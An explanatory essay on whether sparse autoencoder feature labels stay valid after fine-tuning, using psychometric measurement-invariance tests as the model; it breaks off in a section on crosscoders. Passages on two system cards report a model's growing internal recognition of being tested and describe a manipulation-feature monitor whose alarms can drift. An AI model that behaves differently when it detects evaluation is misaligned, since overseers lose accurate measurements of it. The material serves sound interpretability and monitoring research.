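# Do interpretable features mean the same thing before and after fine-tuning?

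## What is a feature dictionary, and what could "the same meaning" be?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a language model's internal activity, each with a short label such as "apology" or "Python code". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, learn a dictionary from one version of a model and use it to see which concepts are active while the model processes a text. But developers keep training their models, to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or to correct its faults, and researchers often reuse the old dictionary on the new version. The labels are then correct only if each feature still measures what it did before.

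### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, a token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This makes it a natural place to look for features.

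Watching single neurons, the units inside a layer, works badly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to unrelated texts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis for the cause, superposition. On this view, a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it gives them directions that are not at right angles. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but dozens fit if the angles between them can be smaller. The directions then interfere with each other, which does little harm as long as few of them are active on the same token.

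A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to find these directions by expressing each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. The entries it finds may not be the ones the model uses, so Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they hope to find in the model. In most papers, "feature" refers to both.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

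Call the activations of one token h. The SAE subtracts a centring vector b_dec from h, compares the result with one stored direction per feature (the rows of a matrix W_enc), and adds a constant for each feature, b_enc. Every feature now has a score. A rule with the name TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

The numbers in z are the feature strengths, and a feature "fires" on a token when its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one vector per active feature, each multiplied by its strength:

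ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which applies SAEs to a vision model, uses this form but sets negative scores to zero before TopK. Each feature has two directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) call the encoder direction the detection direction and the decoder direction, or decoder vector, the representation direction. In many SAEs the two start out equal but can diverge during training.

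In a toy case, each activation has two numbers, the dictionary has three features, and k = 1. Let h = (4, 3), b_dec = (1, 1) and b_enc = 0. Subtracting b_dec from h gives (3, 2). Features A, B and C have encoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), so their scores are 3, 2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. TopK keeps only C, which has the highest score. If C's decoder vector is also (0.6, 0.8), the decoder returns 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.04, 3.72). Subtracting this from h gives an error of (0.96, −0.72), so the squared error is 1.44.

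Training adjusts the matrices, over billions of tokens, to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Instead of TopK, early SAEs used ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty kept most features inactive but also pulled every strength towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active features with TopK, a rule that Makhzani and Frey had introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The other common choice is JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) described in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each feature its own threshold and sets scores below it to zero while leaving scores above it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

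The choice between TopK and JumpReLU matters when a dictionary is applied to another model. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the toy token from (4, 3) to (5.5, 3). C's score rises from 3.4 to 4.3, but C stops firing because A now scores 4.5 and the dictionary keeps only the highest-scoring feature. A JumpReLU dictionary with a threshold of 3.2 on every feature would have shown C at 3.4 before and 4.3 after. With a realistic k, the competition affects mainly the weaker activations, but a TopK feature can still stop firing solely because other features' scores changed.

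Real dictionaries are much bigger. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits public dictionaries that have 16,384 features per layer, with 10 to 20 active on a typical token. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4.

Two measures show how much a dictionary misses. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If the average in the toy case is (1, 1), that guess misses h by (3, 2), a squared error of 13, so the FVU is 1.44 / 13, or about 0.11. The real measure averages over a large sample of tokens. As Lieberum and colleagues point out, FVU doesn't measure whether the missing part mattered to the model. Their main measure is the loss after splicing, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when they replace h with ĥ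 as it runs.

When Gao and colleagues spliced their largest dictionary into GPT-4, the resulting model scored 98.2% on a scale where zero is the score with the residual stream removed entirely. They thought this scale was too generous and preferred to compare the spliced model with models trained using less compute. By that measure, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

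### Where the labels come from

An SAE produces numbered features without names. For a small dictionary, a person can read the texts on which each feature fires and write a description, but with millions of features a second language model has to do it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran dictionaries over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens. They highlighted the tokens on which the feature fired, listed how strongly it fired on each, and asked the model what the snippets had in common. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

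The label depends on which snippets are used to produce it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the labels were precise but failed to cover the weaker ones. Snippets from the whole range sometimes gave labels too broad to be useful. The choice of text also matters. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the sample, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data.

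Researchers score a label by testing whether it predicts when the feature fires. In the older method, simulation, a language model reads the label and guesses the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues proposed two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the model sees snippets of text and picks out those on which the feature should fire. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature should fire on those tokens. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $600 to $700 with either test, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

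A test of a feature's label has to include texts on which the feature doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" earned a high score for this feature, although it is far too broad. Even a plausible label is weak evidence, because automatic labelling can produce one even in random settings (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*).

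Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test a label against the texts on which a feature fires. Paulo and colleagues also devised an intervention score, which tests whether a label fits the text the model writes when the feature is strengthened. They found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple description. Across features, poor fuzzing scores were weakly associated with better intervention scores. So what a feature responds to can differ from what it does, even in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

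### Why old dictionaries travel to new models

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. In that first stage, called pretraining, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went through 12 trillion tokens, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Developers then train the model on example answers to instructions and use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they prefer. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but normally leaves its architecture alone, so the activations have the same length and an old dictionary still runs on the new model. It produces feature strengths with their old labels, whether or not those labels are still accurate.

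One reason to reuse a dictionary is that training new ones can take a lot of compute and storage. To train their set of dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much compute as GPT-3's training took, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). A new dictionary also needs new labels. Its feature number 5,000 has no connection with number 5,000 in the old one, so a researcher who wants to follow a concept over time has to match the two lists first.

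A halfway option is to start with the base model's dictionary and train it further on the chat model's own answers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 3 models. It reports that training was faster and that the resulting dictionaries can be compared directly. The features keep their numbers, but anyone who copies the labels across is assuming that the extra training did not change what the features respond to.

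Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on one of the company's models, describes a case of plain reuse. Anthropic trained a single SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot saved during post-training, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. Features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" were among those whose activation had grown most on tests of misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal representations of being in an artificial test had become stronger. It had first checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. But both are averages over the whole dictionary, which had more than a million features, judging by its numbering. A handful of features could therefore change their content without noticeably affecting either average.

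### Three senses of "the same meaning"

Saying that a feature means the same thing in two versions of a model could mean that it fires on the same kind of text (content), that the model represents the concept along the same vector (direction), or that activating it changes the output in the same way (effect). An invented "apology" feature illustrates how one of these can hold without the others. In the base model it fires on sentences like "I'm sorry I missed your call", it has the decoder vector v, and adding v to the residual stream makes the model more likely to write "sorry".

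*Content changes.* A developer trains the model to politely refuse dangerous requests. The early layers now write v into the residual stream before every refusal as well as on apologies. The vector is the same and still promotes "sorry", but the feature fires on more kinds of text, so "apology" has become a poor label for it.

*Direction changes.* Fine-tuning rotates the model's representation of apologies by 60 degrees, from v to a new vector w, and the later layers adjust to match. A new dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model has a feature that fires on the same sentences and promotes the same words, but the cosine similarity of v and w (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only 0.5. The old dictionary still measures activity along v, so an apology that used to score 4 now scores about 2, and may fall below the threshold or out of the top k. The lower score makes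 the model appear less responsive to apologies, although it treats them exactly as before.

*Effect changes.* A company trains its customer-service assistant never to apologise. The assistant still has to recognise customers' apologies, so the feature fires on the same sentences and its direction is still v. But in the later layers, v now promotes "thank you for your patience".

Each sense also needs a different measurement. Comparing content requires running both models on the same texts and checking when the features fire. Comparing direction requires only the decoder vectors, and Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as a match when the cosine similarity reaches 0.7. Establishing effect requires intervening on the running model.

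### What depends on the answer

Someone who wants to control a model by turning a feature up or down needs the feature's effect to stay the same, but may not care if its label has become a little too narrow. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic reported that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, so it could not explain changes in behaviour just by how much more or less active features became.

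The claim that fine-tuning has given a model a new concept is based mostly on the directions of features. Researchers often test it with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the original and fine-tuned models together.

A monitor that raises an alarm when a "strategic manipulation" feature is unusually strong relies on both what the feature represents and how strongly it normally activates. Anthropic ran such a monitor while training Mythos Preview, flagging transcripts in which the feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. If training amplifies activations along the feature's direction, the monitor will flag more transcripts even when the model behaves no worse.

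The same goes for a claim like "this model represents deception more often than its predecessor". Suppose a deception feature fires on 2 tokens in every 1,000 in the old model and on 3 in the new one. The new model may represent deception 50% more often. The feature may also have begun to fire on warnings about fraud, which the chat assistant often writes. Or the activation vectors may have grown longer, so that faint traces of deception that used to fall just below the threshold now exceed it.

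## How do psychologists check that a test measures the same thing in two groups?

When one group of people scores higher than another on an anxiety questionnaire, its members may be more anxious. They may also understand the questions differently, or choose high ratings more readily. Psychologists have spent decades working out how to tell these explanations apart. They call anxiety a construct, which is something a questionnaire is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from people's answers to several questions, called items. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the answers depend on the construct in the same way in every group.

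### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, made this idea exact with a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. In the notation that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, it reads:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is a person's set of answers, ξ (xi) is the person's level of the construct, g is the group, and F is the distribution of the answers. The vertical bar means "given". In words, people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. For example, if a researcher already knows how anxious someone is, knowing the person's group doesn't help predict the answers.

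The groups can still differ in ξ, and a more anxious group should score higher. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that invariance makes scores comparable but does not make them equal.

The definition covers the whole distribution of answers, not only the average. Meredith justifies this with the case of hiring. If a test is noisier for one group, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of reaching the cutoff score, even if their average scores are the same. Invariance also holds only for a particular way of grouping people. A test that works the same way for men and women may still work differently for younger and older women.

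### The factor model and the four levels

Since nobody can observe ξ, researchers can't check the definition directly. They assume a model of how the construct produces the answers, then compare the model's parameters between groups. The usual choice is the factor model:

x = τ + Λξ + ε

For a single item, τ is the intercept, the expected answer of someone at ξ = 0. The loading λ is the number of points by which the answer rises when ξ rises by one unit, and Λ is the list of loadings for all the items. The residual ε is everything else that affects the answer, including chance. Each level of invariance requires more of these parameters to be equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues list the comparisons that each level permits:

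| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, plus the loadings | How the construct relates to other variables (covariances and unstandardised regression slopes) |
| Scalar | The above, plus the intercepts | The above, plus average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The above, plus the residual variances | The same as under scalar invariance |

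A loading sets the size of the unit and an intercept sets the zero point. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers share a unit but not a zero, so their raw readings show which of two rooms warmed up more, but not which room is warmer. Metric invariance, which requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts, has the same limit. Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. With equal loadings, a researcher can compare how strongly the attitude varies with age in each country. To compare how welcoming the countries are on average, the researcher also needs equal intercepts.

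Most applied studies stop at scalar invariance, because strict invariance doesn't permit any further comparison of the construct itself. Meredith thought that fairness in selecting people required strict invariance, for the reason in his hiring example. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show that scalar invariance is also not enough for comparing average raw scores when the items have only a few ordered answers. Suppose, for example, that people answer "yes" when an inner reaction exceeds 1, and the reaction averages 0 in both groups. If it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, 16% of the first group and 31% of the second answer "yes". The noisier group looks higher on the construct even though the average reaction is the same in both.

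### How a shifted intercept creates a false difference

Take two groups with the same true level of a construct, say ξ = 1, and an item with a loading of 0.8 in both. The intercept is 3.0 in group A and 3.5 in group B, perhaps because a translator chose a milder word for group B's version. The expected answers are

- Group A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8
- Group B: 3.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.3

The observed gap is 0.5. A researcher who assumes equal intercepts has to attribute the gap to a difference in ξ, and divides by the loading to estimate that difference as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If ξ is measured in standard deviations, that is a sizeable estimate, even though the groups don't differ in ξ.

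The error can also hide a real difference. If group B's true level were 0.375, its expected answer would be 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 3.8, the same as group A's. Surveying more people doesn't help in either case, because it averages out the residuals but doesn't change the intercepts.

Unequal loadings also distort comparisons of change. If the loading were 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, a therapy that lowered everyone's anxiety by one unit would appear to work twice as well in the first group.

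### Testing one level after another

The standard procedure is multiple group confirmatory factor analysis, which goes back to work by Jöreskog in 1971. The researcher first fits the factor model to both groups, assigning items to the same constructs in each group but estimating the parameters separately. If that model fits, the researcher refits it with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well and, if needed, the residual variances. The models are nested, meaning that each is a special case of the one before and so can't fit the data better. The researcher therefore checks how much worse each stricter model fits.

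The traditional measure of fit is chi-square, which grows as the averages and covariances the model implies get further from those in the data. The researcher subtracts the looser model's chi-square from the stricter model's and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Meredith applied this method to the scores of 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, on 12 cognitive tests, using a model with three underlying abilities. When he let some tests have different intercepts for women and men, chi-square was 143.27. When he made those intercepts equal, which removed eight free parameters, chi-square rose by 47.78 to 191.05. If the intercepts were really equal, an increase this large would occur by chance in about one in ten million samples. So differences in the three abilities could not explain all the differences in scores. For one of the tests, which measures general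 knowledge, Meredith thought the explanation was almost certainly that these men had more education than the women.

With a large sample, the test detects differences too small to matter, because chi-square grows in proportion to the number of respondents. Suppose a tiny difference in loadings adds 2.5 to the chi-square difference with 500 respondents. With 50,000, it would add 250. If the step imposes five constraints, the usual cutoff is about 11, so the researcher would probably accept equal loadings in the small sample and certainly reject them in the large one.

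Researchers therefore turned to measures that depend less on sample size, above all the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

In the baseline model, the items are uncorrelated. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of free parameters. Misfit in both the numerator and the denominator grows with the sample size, so the ratio stays roughly the same. A model that fits perfectly has a CFI of 1. A common rule of thumb is to accept the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01.

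The two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. *Reciprocal associations among fear of failure, academic buoyancy, and academic procrastination*, a study of primary school pupils over three waves, reports a CFI of 0.963 for the configural model of fear of failure, 0.961 with equal loadings and 0.954 with equal intercepts. Both steps pass the 0.01 rule. But the second step raised chi-square by 35.47 for eight degrees of freedom, an increase that would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 100,000 samples.

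Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found the same conflict in the European Social Survey, which has asked 546,954 people in 39 countries about their trust in other people and in political institutions. The chi-square test rejected even equal loadings across countries. The CFI rule and a similar rule for another fit index gave some support for equal loadings but not for equal intercepts. Neither the test nor these rules measure how much the remaining differences would distort a particular comparison, which researchers usually need to know. A difference that doesn't affect the ranking of countries with very different scores could reverse the order of two countries with similar scores.

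### When only some items are invariant

Full invariance is rare in international surveys, according to Leitgöb and colleagues. Researchers often fall back on partial invariance, where they let the parameters of the items that differ vary between groups and use the remaining items to compare the groups. Suppose two groups have no true difference, and they answer a questionnaire with four items like the one in the example above, only one of which has a shifted intercept. The average answer then differs by 0.125, which a researcher who ignored the shift would read as a true difference of 0.156. If the model has a separate intercept for that item in each group, the other three items correctly show no difference.

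Methodologists disagree about how many items must have equal loadings and intercepts for a comparison between groups. Some consider two enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also later, more detailed simulations in which it worked under various conditions.

Other methods don't require parameters to be exactly equal. A Bayesian method assumes that all the differences are small and pulls them towards zero without forcing them to be zero. Another method, alignment, looks for the common scale on which most parameters agree and only a few differ. When Bratt applied alignment to the trust questions, fewer than 20% of the parameters for trust in other people differed between countries, compared with 20% to 41% for political trust. The set of parameters that differed changed substantially from one survey round to the next, even among the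 12 countries that took part in every round, so an item that fails in one sample may pass in the next. A few differences did recur, such as the one for the item "People are fair" in France.

### Single items and the anchor problem

Researchers in educational testing approach the same problem one item at a time. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if people from different groups who have the same level of the construct answer it differently. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, separate this from "impact", the field's word for a true difference between the groups. For an item with two possible answers, they write the log-odds of a "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") as

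- Reference group: aθ + d
- Other group: (a + γ)θ + d + δ

Here θ is the level of the construct, a corresponds to the loading, and d corresponds to the intercept. If only δ differs from zero, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of θ, which is uniform DIF. If γ differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on θ, and the DIF is non-uniform.

A simple way to look for DIF is to match people from the two groups on their total score and compare their answers to the item being tested. But the total comes from the same questionnaire, so if several items favour one group, matched people from the two groups don't have equal levels of the construct, and the comparison is misleading. Researchers can drop suspicious items from the total and repeat the analysis, but this works only if the items they keep are invariant.

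Researchers assume that these retained items, called anchors, are unchanged and use them to put both groups on one scale. Some such assumption is unavoidable. If a = 1 for every item, adding a constant c to the level of everyone in the second group and subtracting c from δ for every item leaves the log-odds θ + d + δ unchanged. The two descriptions divide the difference between people and items differently, but they predict the same answers.

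Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true values of δ are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The first three are invariant and the last two favour the second group. A researcher who mistakenly chooses the fifth item as the anchor sets its δ to zero, which requires c = 0.8. The five values become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three invariant items now look biased against the second group, the most biased item looks invariant, and the second group's average level of the construct appears 0.8 higher than it is.

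More data of the same kind cannot expose this mistake, because the wrong description fits every possible set of answers as well as the right one. The data do determine the differences between the items' δ values. The fifth item's δ is 0.2 above the fourth's in both descriptions, so a researcher can learn that the two items have moved relative to each other, but not which one moved.

One solution is to assume that most items are invariant and choose the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of δ. That c is the median of the five numbers, here 0, so the method recovers the true values. But like choosing an anchor, this relies on an assumption about the items. If the true values were 0, 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, the median would be 0.7, and the method would classify the three biased items as invariant and the two invariant items as biased. Better evidence for trusting an anchor has to come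 from outside the answers, such as from the item's content or knowledge of how it was translated.

### The same people before and after an intervention

The two groups can also be the same people tested at two times, which is closer to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied programmes for changing organisations, distinguished three kinds of change. For example, managers might rate their own listening skills before and after a training course.

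*Alpha change* is true change on a fixed scale. The managers listen better, and their ratings rise from 4 to 5.

*Beta change* is a recalibration of the scale. The course shows the managers what good listening looks like, so they now give a 4 to behaviour they used to give a 5. Their ratings can fall even though their listening hasn't changed, or stay level while it improves.

*Gamma change* is a change in how people understand the construct. Before the course, the managers took "listening" to mean not interrupting. Afterwards, they took it to include asking questions and acting on the answers, so their two ratings measured different things.

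Health researchers use the term response shift when a patient's answers change because of new standards or understanding rather than a change in condition. In the factor model, alpha change is a change in ξ. Beta change appears mainly in the intercepts and loadings, while gamma change alters which items belong together or how much each item counts. Schmitt tested this approach on answers people gave to a questionnaire about human needs before and after starting a job. He altered the data as beta change should, and the analysis detected the alteration.

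*Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites 2016 work by Fried and colleagues in which several common depression scales failed tests of invariance over time. The scales' factor structure and item parameters both changed between assessments, so a drop in a patient's total score does not necessarily mean that their depression has decreased by the same amount.

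The anchor problem returns here in its most troublesome form. Suppose that respondents become stricter on every item at once, so that each intercept falls by λc. An answer is then

x = τ − λc + λξ + ε = τ + λ(ξ − c) + ε

which is exactly what a true fall of c in the construct would produce. The tests can detect recalibration only when it affects some items more than others.

Bratt found what looks like a real case. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Without an interviewer, people have less reason to give answers that make them look good. Reported trust dropped sharply in the countries that switched and recovered in the next round, when the interviewers came back. Countries that kept their interviewers had no such drop.

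Bratt then checked whether alignment would detect the problem. In the affected round, 6.9% of the parameters for trust in other people differed between countries, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The share for political trust was also lowest in the affected round. So the questionnaire looked *more* invariant when its scores were least comparable. A shift in all the items together would explain this, but Bratt could recognise it only because he knew the method had changed and had other rounds to compare.

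### Do invariance tests reject useful measures?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a questionnaire can also fail the tests and still be useful. Their main example is the Emancipative Values Index, which measures how much people value freedom of choice and equal opportunities. It has repeatedly failed invariance tests across countries. They attribute these failures largely to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends, and consider them "inconclusive" as evidence that people in different countries understand the items differently.

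*Measurement Equivalence?*, Welzel's summary of an earlier version of the argument, describes the mechanism. As a country's average approaches the end of a scale, there is less room for the answers to vary together. If 50% of people in one country say yes to one item and 65% say yes to another, the correlation between the two items can be at most 0.73. If the figures in a second country are 80% and 95%, the gap is still 15 points, but the maximum correlation is only 0.46. Factor analysis works from such correlations, so the items appear less closely related in the second country even if people there read them the same way. Welzel and colleagues would instead judge an index by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

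They also question whether the factor model suits such an index. The model treats answers as effects of one underlying cause, so the items should correlate. But some measures are simply sums, such as Bratt's example of total alcohol consumption, which is meaningful whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply to each point. They find too little theoretical support for treating values as a sum. They note that factor models for ordered answer categories exist, so researchers don't have to use methods that fail near the ends of a scale. They also object that validating an index by its relations with other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

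The last objection is the most serious. Imagine that values are the same everywhere, but a quirk of translation adds half a point to the answers in some countries, which happen to be the most democratic ones. The index will correlate with democracy, as theory predicts, and a researcher will mistake the effect of the translation for proof that the index works. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023) supports this objection with two simulations and with survey data on the index's items about choice. The rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), offers a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on a closed scale produce non-invariance. That strengthens the case against reading every failed invariance test as a difference in meaning, but it doesn't make a correlation with democracy any safer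 as a substitute for the test.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that country averages are safer than individual scores because random errors cancel out. Bratt's results partly support this. Within each survey round, simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores that alignment had corrected for non-invariance. For changes in political trust over time, the correlation was still above 0.97 in most countries, but it fell to 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that a whole country shares. The simple averages and the corrected scores come from the same answers, so they could correlate almost perfectly and still both contain an error like the one the missing interviewers caused.

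## How do those checks carry over to a feature dictionary?

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder has almost the same form as the factor model that psychologists use. With the decoder's error written out, the two equations are

- Questionnaire: x = τ + Λξ + ε
- Dictionary: h = b_dec + W_dec z + ε

Each describes a list of observed numbers as a constant, plus a weighted sum of quantities that nobody observes directly, plus an error. Their parts correspond as follows:

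| Questionnaire | Feature dictionary |
|---|---|
| Group of people | Model version, such as base or chat |
| Respondent | One token in its context |
| Item | One coordinate of the activations |
| Level of the construct, ξ | Feature strengths, z |
| Loadings, Λ | Decoder vectors, W_dec |
| Intercepts, τ | Decoder bias, b_dec |
| Residual, ε | Reconstruction error |
| Rule for turning answers into scores | Encoder |

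There appears to be no published invariance test of a feature dictionary, so applying these checks to one is an adaptation, not an established method. *Case Study: SAE Features*, an undated web page that grades such features by the standards of several sciences, lists their measurement invariance as "Not tested". The closest published work concerns language models' answers, not their activations. Sühr and colleagues, for instance, demonstrate a lack of invariance with a personality test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that similar factor labels are not enough to make scores comparable between groups. Similarly, copying feature labels from one model version to the next is not enough to make the features comparable.

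The correspondence is loosest at the encoder. In a questionnaire study, the invariance tests compare the parameters of the equation, and scoring people is a separate step. Someone who uses a dictionary sees only the scores z that the encoder computes, and another encoder might do equally well with different scores. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but picks different features on some inputs.

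The toy dictionary from earlier shows how this can happen. Its decoder vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If two features may fire at once, the point (3, 2) can be written as either 3A + 2B or 1.5A + 2.5C. Feature B has a strength of 2 in the first version and 0 in the second, although the decoder vectors are identical.

A single fixed encoder can also be unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features in TopK dictionaries can stop activating when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. This happens mostly to rare features, and the distance between a feature's score and the cutoff helps predict it. So even within one model, an identical decoder vector doesn't guarantee that a feature will activate consistently on texts with the same meaning.

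### The four levels for a dictionary

With that caveat, each level of invariance has a counterpart:

| Level | What is equal in both model versions | Example of a claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The list of features, which rebuilds both models' activations acceptably | "Both models have this feature" |
| Metric | The above, plus the decoder vectors | "In both models, the feature is 3 units stronger on apologies than on thank-you notes" |
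| Scalar | The above, plus the decoder bias | "The chat model has a higher average strength on this feature" |
| Strict | The above, plus the size and pattern of the reconstruction error | "A cutoff set on the old model is equally error-prone on the new one" |

The configural level carries over only in part. For a questionnaire, it specifies which items measure which construct. A decoder vector normally has a non-zero entry for every coordinate, so a feature dictionary has no such pattern to compare. Only the list of features is left, and even the features may not match one to one.

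In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained with different random seeds on a tiny story-writing model. They matched features by how their activity overlapped, measured as average squared strength. A feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" in one dictionary had 98.75% of its activity matched to a single feature in the other. But the matched activity made up only 54.76% of the second feature's total, so it also covered something else.

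At the scalar level, a shift in the bias creates a false difference just as a shifted intercept does. Suppose fine-tuning adds (0.5, 0.5) to every token's activations. The old toy dictionary still subtracts its old bias, so feature C's score rises by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 on every token. C's average strength goes up even if the model treats C's concept exactly as before.

A dictionary with thousands of features is unlikely to pass any of these levels as a whole, and most uses don't require it to. Partial invariance is more realistic, but it works differently here. Psychologists let the parameters of a few items differ between groups. Those items correspond to coordinates, but an interpretability researcher would want to know which features have changed.

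Features can't be judged in complete isolation, though, because their directions overlap. Suppose a "gratitude" feature is active at strength 5 and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the encoder direction for "apology". The gratitude feature then adds 1.5 to the apology score. If fine-tuning turns the gratitude vector so that the similarity becomes 0.5, the feature adds 2.5 instead, and the apology score rises by 1 although nothing about apologies has changed.

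A feature can also pass all four levels and still have the wrong label. In the earlier example where the model writes the old apology vector before polite refusals, the decoder vector, bias and error can all stay the same, and z really is higher before refusals. The texts that produce a high z have changed, but the equation has no term for that or for what later layers do with the vector. These checks therefore mainly test whether the *direction* has stayed the same.

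A researcher can test the label by treating the whole feature as one item. People rate how apologetic each text is, and the researcher checks whether texts with the same rating activate the feature as strongly after fine-tuning as before. This is a test for differential item functioning that uses the rating as the level of the construct.

### One change, three study designs

Most studies of fine-tuning use one of three designs, each of which forces different parts of the equation to be the same before and after. Any change then has to appear in the other parts.

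*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reuses the base model's dictionary, which fixes the loadings, the intercepts and the encoder. This assumes scalar invariance instead of testing it. Whatever doesn't fit goes into the reconstruction error or distorts the feature strengths. In the earlier example where the apology vector rotates by 60 degrees, an apology of strength 4 reads as 2. If no other features pick up the rest of the vector, which has a length of about 3.46, the squared error is 12 out of a total of 16.

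The error is therefore worth checking, but an overall figure can hide a poor fit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a vision model in which one direction accounted for 96% of the variation in the activations. The dictionary's FVU was 0.013 overall but 0.34 for the remaining content. After an intervention on 50 neurons cut that direction's share to 4%, the overall FVU rose to 0.41, but the content FVU rose only to 0.43. So a change in overall FVU between two model versions may be a poor guide to how well the dictionary fits the features of interest.

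**Training a crosscoder.** A crosscoder has one set of strengths for both models but separate decoder vectors, biases and errors:

- h_base = b_base + W_base z + ε_base
- h_chat = b_chat + W_chat z + ε_chat

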